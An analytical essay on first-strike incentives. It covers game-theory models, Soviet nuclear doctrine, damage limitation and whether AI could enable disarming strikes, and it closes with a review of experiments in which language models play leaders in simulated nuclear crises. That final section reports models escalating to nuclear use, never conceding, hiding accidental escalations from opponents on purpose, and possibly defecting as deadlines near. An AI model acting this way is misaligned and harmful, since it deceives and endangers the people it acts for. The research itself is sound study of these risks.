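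Military inequality can therefore help keep the peace, contrary to what the predation test suggests. A stronger A is more tempted by predation because it gains more from a surprise attack. But A also has little to fear from moving second, and a very weak B does almost as badly in a simultaneous war as in a surprise attack. Suppose F is 9 for A and 1 for B, and each has a pre-emptive incentive of 0.5. The left side is 1 × 9 and the right is 0.25, so these unequal rivals can keep a peace that the equal ones could not. If A's strength raised its F above 10, the rule would fail. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

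Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that adding weapons to both sides makes every kind of war worse, so F, W and S all fall. A lower F always makes the predation test easier to pass, but the fear test becomes harder if S falls by more than F and W combined. Starting from the protected case, suppose new weapons reduce F from 8 to 7, W from 2 to 1, and S from 1 to −3. Attacking a peaceful rival becomes less tempting, but the sum in the fear test rises from −1 to 1, and the peace fails.

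Far more destructive weapons can restore it. If F, W and S were −9, −10 and −11, the sum would be −18. The authors suggest that semi-automatic guns may destabilize while nuclear weapons deter, which would fit both the civil wars in Africa and the absence of direct war between the superpowers. They do not test this explanation against data on wars.

The result for very destructive weapons also assumes that the gain from pre-empting is smallest when arsenals are very large. That is plausible if enough weapons survive any attack to destroy the attacker, but less so if a first strike can disarm the victim. In the example of the 100 missile silos, the side that waited was left with five despite its large arsenal. An attack on a command network may be closer to the guns than to the bombs, because it causes limited destruction overall but could leave a surprised state much worse off than one that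 had already switched to its backups.

Outside help to end a war has a similarly mixed effect. If everybody knows what peace is worth, the promise of a late ceasefire encourages attacks, because it spares the attacker some of the painful years that would otherwise deter it. When the sides fear each other, the same promise can prevent a war if the victim of a surprise attack would keep falling further behind, because a ceasefire then limits how much a side can lose by waiting. If the victim would recover and hit back effectively, only an early ceasefire helps. For A and B, much would depend on how long a state needs to rebuild a damaged command network.

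Chassang and Padró i Miquel leave out bargaining, biased leaders and each side's decision about how much to arm. Because arsenals stay fixed, neither side has reason to attack out of fear that it will be weaker later. Their result on inequality therefore applies less well to a rivalry in AI, where a state that could live with a stronger rival might still strike before the rival became too strong. They also assume that any attack ends the peace. But A and B could survive a minor intrusion and answer it in kind, perhaps by sabotaging the system that carried it out, so retaliation may protect the rule better against small violations than against a strike meant to be decisive.

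### Attacks that come from too little fear

Some rivals take risks because they expect the other side to give way. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) compares this kind of conflict with one driven by fear. Two sides share a disputed territory, and each can leave things as they are or send its forces to take a larger share. If only one sends forces, the other can concede or fight, but the challenger cannot withdraw. If both send forces, they go to war. Neither knows how much the other would lose or gain from a challenge, for example through sanctions or support at home.

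A sensible challenger demands the most that its opponent would give up without a fight. Suppose A would have a 40 percent chance of winning the whole territory if it resisted, and that the territory's value is proportional to its size. If A's losses from war would equal 10 percent of the territory's value, A will accept any demand that leaves it at least 30 percent. If they would equal 30 percent, A will accept being left with 10 percent. A more destructive war therefore makes a challenge more profitable for B, and war breaks out if A reasons the same way and both challenge at once. If war becomes more destructive still, the danger eventually falls, because B can gain no more than the whole territory, while the war that follows a double challenge keeps getting worse.

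Baliga and Sjöström see this pattern in the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When asked whether it was worth a war to the Soviet Union, he said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". He expected fear to make the Americans leave Berlin to him.

In the game theorists call Chicken, each side is more aggressive when it expects the other to be timid, and wars come from failed deterrence. In a Stag Hunt, each side is more aggressive when it expects aggression, and wars come from a lack of trust. In the model, a high cost of war produces Chicken. A low cost produces a Stag Hunt if moving first brings a large advantage and losing territory hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

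The remedies also differ between Stag Hunt and Chicken. In an earlier version of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) recall their previous findings that in a Stag Hunt, talks between the two sides can restore trust, while a hawkish third party can set off a spiral of fear by sending alarming messages. In Chicken, hawkish outsiders cannot do this, but pacifists can prevent a war by persuading one side to back down. If B plants malware in A's command network because it thinks A would never go to war over malware, further assurances that A is peaceful will probably encourage B.

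The model does not cover every attack on a network, because it assumes that a state that holds back can always concede and so is never drawn into war against its will. Baliga and Sjöström note that if surprise attacks led automatically to war, a high cost of war and a large first-mover advantage could produce a conflict driven by fear. Planted malware that B can still remove may resemble the Berlin crisis, whereas a strike that disables A's headquarters is closer to the surprise attack in Chassang and Padró i Miquel. The main game is also played only once. In an extension, each side's gains become the new status quo, and an opponent that loses territory may try to recover it later.

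### Being able to back down

A state that strikes first out of fear does so because it sees no better option, so its decision depends largely on its alternatives. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody does it. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody strikes first, and argued that earlier work had paid too much attention to the first-strike advantage, only one of several factors.

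Powell (1990) later extended the result to more than two nuclear powers in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory: The Search for Credibility*. The chapter considers how likely war must seem before a state would judge a first strike justified. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable if this threshold is above (M − 1) / M, which is two thirds for three powers and three quarters for four. An agreement between A and B may therefore become harder to sustain once a third power joins the crisis, even if neither A nor B has changed.

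Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes crises in which a state can either quit and accept a loss or hang on and accept more risk that events will get out of control. He defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Suppose prevailing is worth 10 to state A, giving in is worth 6, and a nuclear strike is worth −30. A should hang on as long as the risk is below 10 percent, because at 10 percent the gamble is also worth 6. If giving in were worth only 2, A would accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

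When it is clear which side has more resolve, the less resolute side has no reason to start a crisis it will lose. Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, a state that loses its resolve can back down.

Neither side can back down in the model of Chassang and Padró i Miquel. In the original example, A attacked because, at even odds, attacking was worth 5 and holding back was worth 3.5. A would concede instead if that ended the dispute and left it with 6. But this works only if B then stops. A predatory B might take the concession and attack anyway, and a merely ambitious B might learn to demand more, as in the contests over territory that Baliga and Sjöström describe. Being able to back down makes war less likely, but it can leave the more cautious state steadily worse off.

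Retaliation and the value of continued peace may not entirely remove the danger of a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner, 1991) models rivals who have incomplete information and a reason to strike first. In the model, a state's counterforce strategies convince its opponent that it might attack as a last resort, but don't let it attack with confidence. If system A believes that system B might attack as a last resort, A has to push B less hard, but it also has a reason to worry when B seems to be running out of choices.

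The designers of an autonomous system partly determine how many choices it has. A system that can only wait or attack leaves its government in the position of the two fearful sides in the table, even if the government would gladly make a concession. It would help if the system could pause an operation and refer the decision to a person, and if B had a channel for proposing terms. Both depend on a working command network, so by attacking A's network, B might destroy the means by which A would have given in.

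## Damage limitation: the case for striking first and what it does to the other side

A state that thinks war is coming anyway may strike first to suffer less in it. B can reduce the harm A could do to it by agreeing with A on limits, for example that neither will attack cities, or by destroying A's weapons before A uses them. Strategists call the second approach *damage limitation*, a term that also covers intercepting weapons in flight.

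Striking first to limit damage conflicts with mutual restraint. A can keep to agreed limits only if it can safely hold weapons back, which it cannot do if it expects to lose them. A also needs a working command network to keep to the limits, and B would want to destroy that network early.

### When striking first reduces the damage

Suppose A has 100 nuclear weapons that can reach B. If B waits and A attacks, all 100 hit B. If B strikes first, 10 survive and A fires them in return. Striking therefore costs B 10 hits, while waiting costs it 100 hits multiplied by the chance that A attacks. At a 5 percent chance, waiting costs 5 hits on average, so B should wait. At 20 percent it costs 20, so B should strike. The two options are equal at 10 percent. If 60 of A's weapons would survive, striking first would pay only above 60 percent. In general, B limits its damage by striking first if

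**chance of war > hits if B strikes first / hits if A strikes first**

Schelling's model also produces a threshold, but it counts what each side gains by winning. Here B gains nothing from victory and would much rather have peace. It attacks because it prefers 10 certain hits to a large enough chance of 100, and that chance can be small when few weapons would survive B's strike. B might think peace is 85 percent likely and still reduce its expected losses by starting the war.

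Counting hits overstates the case for striking, because A would aim its few surviving weapons at B's largest cities. If 10 hits did 40 percent of the harm that 100 would do, the threshold would rise from 10 to 40 percent. B also cannot be sure how many weapons would survive. If B sees a 30 percent chance that its attack leaves 60 weapons instead of 10, it should expect 25 hits, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 25 percent.

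Missile defences can instead lower the threshold. If B's interceptors stop half of whatever A fires, B takes 50 hits after waiting and 5 after striking, so the threshold stays at 10 percent. But suppose B has ten interceptors, each of which stops one weapon. They would stop only 10 of the 100 weapons A could fire if B waited, but they could stop all 10 that survived a first strike. B would then do better to strike, however small the chance of war. A therefore has reason to worry even about a defence that could never stop a full attack. The CIA had a similar worry about the Soviet Union, which had a large programme to protect its leaders and might have been able to deploy missile defences across the country.

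The calculation also depends on how likely B thinks agreed limits are to hold. Suppose B believes that a war started by A would have a 90 percent chance of staying limited, with only 10 weapons hitting B. B would then expect an average of 19 hits if A attacked, and striking first would reduce the expected number of hits only if the chance of A attacking were above about 53 percent. If B thinks limits have an even chance of holding, the threshold falls to 18 percent, and if B thinks limits are impossible, it returns to 10 percent. A state that does not believe in mutual restraint therefore has more reason to strike first, and doing so destroys any restraint that might have existed.

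### How the threatened side responds

A can make a first strike less attractive to B by ensuring that more of A's weapons would survive the attack or be fired before it lands. Assume that A has 100 missiles, all in silos, and that B's attack destroys 90 percent of the missiles in silos. If A moves half its missiles onto mobile launchers that B cannot find, 5 survive in silos and 50 on the launchers, for a total of 55. A could instead leave them all in silos and adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy weapons land. If this works half the time, A fires 100 missiles in half the cases and 10 in the other half, which also averages 55.

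| A's precautions | Hits if A strikes first | Hits if B strikes first | B gains by striking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Half the missiles mobile | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Launch on warning that works half the time | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| None, and B has ten interceptors | 90 | 0 | 0% |

Mobile missiles and launch on warning have the same effect on B's calculation, but mobile missiles are safer because A can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Launch on warning gives A only minutes to check, and launching on a false alarm would start a war.

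B has to include A's false alarms in its estimate of the chance of war. Suppose they raise it from 8 to 12 percent. That is still far below the 55 percent threshold, so B should wait. But if B believes it could blind A's sensors or cut its command network just before the attack, it would expect A's missiles to still be in their silos when B's weapons landed. The threshold would then be 10 percent, and B would strike because A's policy, which was meant to discourage an attack, had raised B's estimate above it.

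### Why Soviet planners wanted to strike first

The Soviet Union was the fullest test of this problem. While American strategists were working out how to keep a nuclear war limited, Jack Snyder warned in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a report for the American research organisation RAND, that Soviet leaders might not abide by American notions of mutual restraint in the choice of targets and weapons. He argued that historical, institutional and political factors had given the Soviet Union its own way of thinking about strategy, and that American ideas about limited nuclear war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs.

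He added three caveats. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deeply rooted beliefs could slowly change with technology and other conditions. In a real crisis, the temptations and constraints of the moment might matter as much as doctrine.

After the Cold War, Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, used interviews with retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials to check what American analysts had believed. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, presented the testimony to the Pentagon in a study for the contractor BDM. The study became public with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Hines's conclusion in his thesis is milder than that title. He found that most American officials and analysts had understood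 the basic Soviet aims, but that some had portrayed the Soviet Union as much more aggressive than it was.

The interviews leave little doubt that the preference for pre-emption was real in the 1960s. General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, said crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach the warhead. An American attack would have arrived long before they finished. The silos gave little protection, and planners doubted that orders would get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a missile-force committee on technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack. The missile force's own institute estimated 10 percent. Kalashnikov blamed poor communications in particular, because only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

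Memories of the German surprise attack in 1941 also inclined Soviet leaders towards striking first. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, reportedly said he did not want to repeat the mistakes of that year by waiting to be struck on the head. This is an example of the kind of historical influence Snyder had in mind.

Soviet targeting followed the logic of damage limitation. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union would have aimed a pre-emptive strike at the weapons and command centres that the United States could use to retaliate, but a retaliatory strike at cities. An American attack on Soviet missiles would therefore have made the Soviet response worse for American civilians, if enough missiles survived.

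But Soviet planners did not expect to benefit from a first strike. In 1968 the leading Soviet missile institute showed Grechko calculations in which the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or second. Hines describes a military that preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about whether it could. Danilevich said that the political leaders never discussed starting a nuclear war, although some plans and exercises included a first strike. In the terms used earlier, these planners were more like a fearful rival than a predatory one, even if their writing about victory suggested otherwise.

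### How the preference changed

The Soviet shift toward retaliation began with a dispute over strengthening missile silos. In 1966 the construction chief at the defence ministry objected that the money needed would buy 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the missile institute, replied sarcastically that the chief could build even more out of wood. Mozzhorin eventually won. In July 1969 the Defence Council, which brought together the most senior civilian and military leaders, accepted that the Soviet Union should be able to retaliate after an American attack. This led to a doctrine of launching while under attack.

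Grechko signed the decision and then obstructed it. He preferred large numbers of missiles to well-protected ones, and he delayed work on stronger silos and mobile launchers for years. After his death in 1976, many officers still disliked the idea of waiting for an attack.

Technology gradually made waiting less dangerous. By the mid-1970s an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and crews could fire within about a minute of receiving it. With new radars and satellites to detect an attack, the Soviet Union could launch its missiles while the American ones were still in the air. Planners called this a retaliatory-meeting strike and preferred it to both pre-emption and waiting to be hit.

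Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that the General Staff never really accepted pure retaliation and continued to plan for a launch on either tactical warning, when missiles are already on their way, or strategic warning, when there are signs that the enemy is preparing to attack. Launching on strategic warning is pre-emption. In the early 1980s the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, had an institute study a fast, low-flying missile attack on American silos. The institute advised against it because the missiles would be too inaccurate. Hines concludes that leaders had renounced pre-emption as policy, but that the military might still have turned to it in a crisis.

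*Surprise And Preemption In Soviet Nuclear Strategy* (Skaggs, 1983), a National War College study that drew on unclassified Soviet military writings, concluded that the Soviet Union preferred a massive surprise attack and kept launch on warning as a fallback. But according to the interviews, planners by then preferred launch on warning and kept a massive surprise attack as the fallback. Skaggs also treated surprise and pre-emption as roughly the same thing, which makes it hard to tell a state that plans to start a nuclear war from one that would attack only if it saw the enemy preparing to.

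In a later RAND study, *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, Edward Warner (1989) still found a strong leaning towards pre-emption, especially in Europe. He thought the Soviet military was determined to be the first to use nuclear weapons there with potentially decisive effect. The generals Hines interviewed insisted that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons first. But they expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons once it was losing, and they meant to detect its preparations and strike before it could fire.

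East German records of military exercises support this account. The historian Beatrice Heuser found that in every exercise NATO was the first to prepare for nuclear use, although the German defence ministry cited the records as evidence of Soviet plans for a nuclear first strike. Warner and the generals may largely have been describing the same plan. The distinction would have done little to reassure NATO, which could have set off the attack it feared by moving its nuclear weapons merely to protect them.

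By the early 1980s the General Staff also had a way to limit damage without nuclear weapons. In a war in Europe, conventional missiles, aircraft and airborne troops would attack NATO's airfields, nuclear storage sites and command posts. Ground forces would then try to capture most of its short-range nuclear weapons in the first few days, before the allies could agree to use them. The aim was to keep the war from becoming nuclear. But a NATO commander about to lose his nuclear weapons would have had a reason to ask permission to fire them.

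### Whether Soviet leaders would have kept to limits

Soviet officials publicly threatened a massive response to even one American nuclear weapon, but the General Staff was less rigid in private. From 1976 its view of a major war included a phase of limited nuclear strikes between the conventional fighting and an all-out exchange. From 1978 officers discussed how to answer a small American attack. If the United States launched 20 strikes, the Soviet Union might reply with 15 or 30, but officers thought it best to match the number and hit similar targets. Danilevich described a plan to fire six missiles at targets in Europe and two at the continental United States. He admitted the officers closest to this work had no idea how it would turn out.

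The idea did not spread far beyond the General Staff. A former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces denied that they had ever planned or practised selective strikes. Vitalii Kataev, who spent 18 years in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry, said that the leadership never accepted limited use. Hines then asked him what the leaders would have done if three American missiles had hit isolated military targets in Siberia and the Far East. Kataev stood up, struggled for an answer and finally said, "I just don't know."

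Snyder was therefore right that the United States could not count on the Soviet Union to follow American rules. But he might have been wrong about a particular crisis, as his third caveat allowed. In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev heard that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of Soviet industry. He then had to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich remembered him turning pale, trembling and asking Grechko more than once whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders took part in no other nuclear exercise up to 1990 and left the planning to the military. So the officers who most favored pre-emption wrote the plans, but politicians who dreaded using nuclear weapons would make the final decision.

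Warner reached a similar conclusion by examining Soviet capabilities. He found that Soviet planners rejected the idea of a very limited nuclear war, but that control over the first use of nuclear weapons was tight enough for leaders to impose many kinds of limits on themselves. Hines's sources agree that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had replaced a command system built only for massive strikes with one that could launch from individual sites. The Soviet Union could therefore have held back regardless of its doctrine, but nobody outside the leadership, and perhaps nobody in it, could have said whether it would.

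All this testimony has weaknesses. Retired officers have reasons to describe their plans as defensive, and much of the detail comes from Danilevich. Hines could not get useful documents from the party and defence ministry archives for the years after 1960. But the interviewees also admitted awkward facts, such as that the Soviet Union had sought superiority while claiming to want parity. Their accounts largely match lectures from the General Staff's academy that an Afghan colonel copied between 1973 and 1975. The lectures rule out pre-emption against the United States itself, but leave it open in a war in Europe.

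### How each side misread the other

Each superpower took precautions that looked to the other like preparations for a first strike. Satellite photographs showed Soviet planners that American missile silos had little cover and stood close together. Soviet tests suggested that a nuclear explosion at ground level could disable a missile a kilometre away. The General Staff concluded that the American missiles could not survive an attack and that the United States must therefore intend to fire them first.

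American planners counted a silo as destroyed only if it suffered permanent damage that a satellite could see, whereas Soviet planners were content to put the missile out of action for a few hours. Each side seems to have assumed that the other used the same standard, so Americans underestimated how vulnerable the Soviet Union felt. When Soviet crews learned to launch within a minute, most American observers thought they were preparing for pre-emption, although the main purpose was to fire the missiles before losing them.

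The number of Soviet missiles was misleading for another reason. Hines found that the defence industry often produced more weapons than the military had asked for, because factories and ministries wanted to keep their production lines running. American analysts who assumed that generals had ordered every missile for a purpose concluded that the Soviet Union planned to fight and win a nuclear war. Similarly, A could overestimate B's willingness to strike first if it judged B only by the size of its drone fleet.

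The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack on its leaders. By the late 1970s it had probably deployed rockets of the kind associated with Perimeter, which could broadcast launch orders. Hines's sources disagreed about whether it had also adopted an automatic trigger for them, the Dead Hand. Leaders would switch this on in a crisis, and it would then need no further human decision. Kataev said it had entered service. Surikov, who said he had worked on its design, and Danilevich both said the Soviet Union had never adopted it, and Danilevich explained that it had seemed too dangerous and unreliable. Such a device would discourage an attack on the command network. It would also take the decision away from leaders who, judging by Brezhnev, might have hesitated.

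### The debate over China

American strategists have had a similar argument about China. In 2016 Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter published *Should the United States Reject MAD?* in the journal *International Security*. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser and Fetter advised the United States not to try to escape it with China. They expected China to protect enough of its weapons to keep the damage very high, and they thought an ability to limit damage would do little to help the United States deter attacks on its allies. They also thought this ability would increase the pressure on both sides to escalate in a crisis or a conventional war, and make the United States look more hostile.

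The journal published replies the following year. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long took a more favorable view of damage limitation. Their historical research suggested that the United States had been quite good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that Soviet leaders had taken the threat to their forces seriously. Matthew Kroenig has long argued that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis and is therefore more likely to prevail.

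Powell's definition of resolve shows how much this advantage depends on feasibility. In the earlier example, a state for which a nuclear strike was worth −30 would run a risk of up to 10 percent. If damage limitation improved that value to −10, the state would run a risk of up to 20 percent, but an improvement to −28 would raise the limit to only about 10.5 percent. Kroenig's argument is therefore strong if a first strike would save most American cities, but not if it would save only a few.

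China's arsenal has since grown to about 600 warheads, which supports Glaser and Fetter's argument on this point. An attack that destroys 95 percent of the arsenal would leave 10 warheads out of 200, but 30 out of 600.

The Soviet interviews support Green and Long's view that an opponent notices threats to its forces. The Soviets estimated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. But the interviews also show the reaction that Glaser and Fetter feared. Soviet leaders put their missiles on a hair trigger, and the military kept pre-emption in reserve because it doubted that its forces and command links would survive. If China reacted the same way, the United States would be making war more likely in exchange for making it somewhat less destructive.

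### Whether AI could make a disarming strike work

AI might help an attacker find mobile launchers and submarines in large amounts of sensor data and then track them until a weapon arrives. As Horowitz's point about moving launchers implies, a disarming strike has to do both, so success at only one helps less than it might seem.

Suppose A has 100 mobile launchers. B's AI system finds 90 percent of them, and a weapon aimed at one of those has an 80 percent chance of hitting it before it moves. B destroys 72 launchers on average and leaves 28. Even if B found every launcher, 20 would survive. To leave only 10, B would need to raise both rates to about 95 percent. To have an even chance of leaving none, it would need a 99.3 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

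These figures assume that each launcher escapes independently of the others. But AI systems can make the same mistake repeatedly, so if A finds a type of camouflage that fools B's system, A might save half its launchers at once. An average of 10 survivors could mean that 10 survive every time, or that none survive in nine cases out of ten and all 100 survive in the tenth. Few leaders would see these as the same gamble, even though the threshold is 10 percent in both cases.

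B would have trouble finding out which gamble it faced. It can test its system on its own launchers and on A's peacetime movements, but A would probably move and hide its launchers differently once it expected an attack. A can also use AI to plan those movements or design decoys. Neither the arithmetic nor Horowitz settles whether AI favours the attacker, and the danger depends partly on what each side believes. Soviet planners shortened their launch times without proof that an American disarming strike would succeed, and A might do the same because of exaggerated reports about B's AI.

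Attacking A's command network may be easier than finding its launchers. If all 100 of A's missiles survive but only 10 crews can receive an order to fire, B suffers no more at first than if it had destroyed 90. Kalashnikov's complaint about the single cable to the Far East shows how much can depend on a few links. An AI system good at breaking into networks could therefore limit damage without finding any launchers, which makes the rule between A and B especially tempting to break.

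However, A would still have its missiles. It could restore its links within hours, or it could have given its commanders permission in advance to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. B would need to destroy the missiles before A restored its links or the commanders fired, without knowing how long it had. Backup links would let A wait. If A instead lets its forces fire whenever they lose contact, an ordinary breakdown or clumsy espionage by B's system could start the war.

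## How AI models behave when a first strike is open to them

The reasons for striking first covered so far are those of B's government. If the government leaves the decision to an AI model, the model may have tendencies that nobody in the government chose. Researchers have looked for such tendencies mainly in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, by having the models play leaders or advisers in an imaginary crisis.

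The first results date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let five models run invented nations, and all five escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. A 2025 follow-up had similar results with twelve newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Most of this early work used single decisions or very simple games, in which a model had no time to build a reputation or learn from its opponent's behaviour.

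### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran much longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a far larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

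On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then publicly signaled an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful option gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game.

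Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the model whose choice was replaced learned that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
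| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war, chosen deliberately | 0 games | 1 game | 0 games |
| All-out nuclear war, caused by an accident | 0 games | 0 games | 2 games |

At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95 percent of the games, but moves at this level were a small share of all moves. Payne lists 28 that the opponent had a chance to answer, out of about 650 moves in total. Even if both sides had also ended every game with such a move, the share would be only about 11 percent. The count also includes some threats, because two of the options ranked above tactical use threaten cities without attacking them. AI Frontiers therefore overstates the result when it describes models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. It also endorses a newspaper headline that called them more willing than humans to start a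 nuclear war, which the game cannot show because no humans played it.

Even a low rate of first strikes per move can add up to a high risk over a whole crisis, as it did when Schelling let his players move repeatedly.

### Deliberate attacks and accidents

Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two happened when the accident rule turned GPT-5.2's lesser actions into attacks on cities. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a series of tactical strikes that it described as limited to military targets in the disputed territory. The final warning is one step below all-out war, so a system that stops there avoids war on that scale only if no accident happens.

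The models also handled accidental escalations badly. At least one occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne invited the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none did. Some reasoned that the ambiguity was useful because the opponent might think them reckless. Their opponents, who could not tell that the escalation was an accident, usually took it as evidence of aggression.

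Schelling's warning-system model describes this spiral, except that here one side knows the alarm is false and says nothing. A hotline between A and B would not help if neither system used it to admit a mistake. Their governments would have to require such admissions in advance, and each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's explanation.

### Fear of being struck first

One of Payne's scenarios, with a limit of 15 turns, gave both sides a strong incentive to strike first. He told each model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

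Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in this scenario, on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. It noted that GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning three times in a row, and concluded that the signals were cover for a real attack. In a game against Gemini, by contrast, Claude pointed out that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a false report could cause the war it was trying to prevent, so it began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won.

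Gemini's attack is weak evidence that models prefer to strike first, because Payne's instructions practically told it to. In the terms of the fear test, they set the payoff from being surprised so low that striking first was the sensible choice for anyone who believed them. Claude's doubts are more interesting because, like Petrov's in 1983, they were about how reliable the warning was. But this was a single game, and Claude later exploited the opponent it had calmed.

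In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose between attacking and doing nothing in each of up to ten periods. Any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a successful surprise attack, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. He used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, and ran each version of the game 80 times.

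War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games. Nearly all of these wars began in the first period, so two models that got through it almost always stayed at peace until the end. The models showed more restraint than their instructions called for, because the instructions ranked a surprise attack above peace. When the models attacked, they often explained it as a precaution. With a third player who could also attack, the share of games with a war rose to 81 percent, in line with Powell's result that crises become harder to stabilize as more powers join.

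Letting the models send each other messages cut the share of wars to 42.5 percent. The messages were not binding, unlike a program that the other side can read and check, but the models used them to propose informal rules and promise restraint. In the wars that remained, one-sided attacks were more common. Messaging apparently reduced attacks made out of caution but not those made for the better payoff, and it may have left the targets of the latter less prepared. A would face the same problem if it tried to reassure B without knowing whether B was fearful or predatory.

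### Deadlines and a reputation for restraint

In nine of Payne's games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. GPT-5.2 was very restrained in these games, reaching nuclear use in one out of six, and it lost every game against another model. Its opponents inferred that they could safely escalate because it rarely carried out its threats. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, although they were playing a different scenario.

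The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 now reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of its games and won six. In one game, where its government faced overthrow if it lost, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats.

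Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation to achieve surprise, but its public signal on that turn matched the action it chose. Gemini could not react to the signal because the rules kept signals hidden until both sides had moved. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.2 was being deceptive. It may have changed its behaviour when the deadline approached, which would be just as dangerous for an opponent that had learned to trust it.

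The deadlines came with different stories, so they may not be the only cause. In the game about an overthrown government, for instance, the models were told to consider all options, including nuclear ones. Chupilkin's experiment isolates the effect better. All of his games could last up to ten periods, but he told the models this in only one version. All 80 games in that version ended in war. Game theory predicts this for payoffs like his. Both sides attack in the last period because there is no future peace left to protect. Knowing this, they have no peace to protect in the period before either, and so on back to the start.

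A and B do not know when their rivalry will end, but there can be deadlines within it. A ceasefire might freeze the front line at midnight, or B might learn that A will close a security hole tomorrow. A model that has kept the rule for months could break it in the last hour before such a deadline, and A could not predict this from the model's record.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank, objects that abstract games like Payne's reveal little about how real conflicts escalate. Keay gave models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and ran hundreds of simulated conflicts over Taiwan and elsewhere. The models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose the conventional war in a region, not when the state itself was about to fall. The strikes were usually limited. Keay gives no rates,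 so his results are hard to compare directly with Payne's. But both suggest that imminent defeat can lead a model to break a limit even if it does not expect the other side to strike first.

### Why the models never conceded

Eight of the 30 options in Payne's game were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and the models never chose any of them. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves. When they were losing, they at most reduced the violence.

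A side that can back down has less reason to strike first out of fear. Payne's models could back down but did not, so giving a system more options may not be enough. He suggests that training may have made escalation easier for them to learn than giving in, or that they saw every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game gave the models little reason to concede. A model that made a concession lost territory and got no settlement in return, since the opponent could take the territory and keep attacking. Only complete surrender ended the dispute, and it meant losing. In Powell's crises, by contrast, a state that gives in keeps something and the danger stops. The scenarios also included warnings that a model that backed down would lose allies or invite further challenges. A human player who cared only about the score might have avoided concessions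 too.

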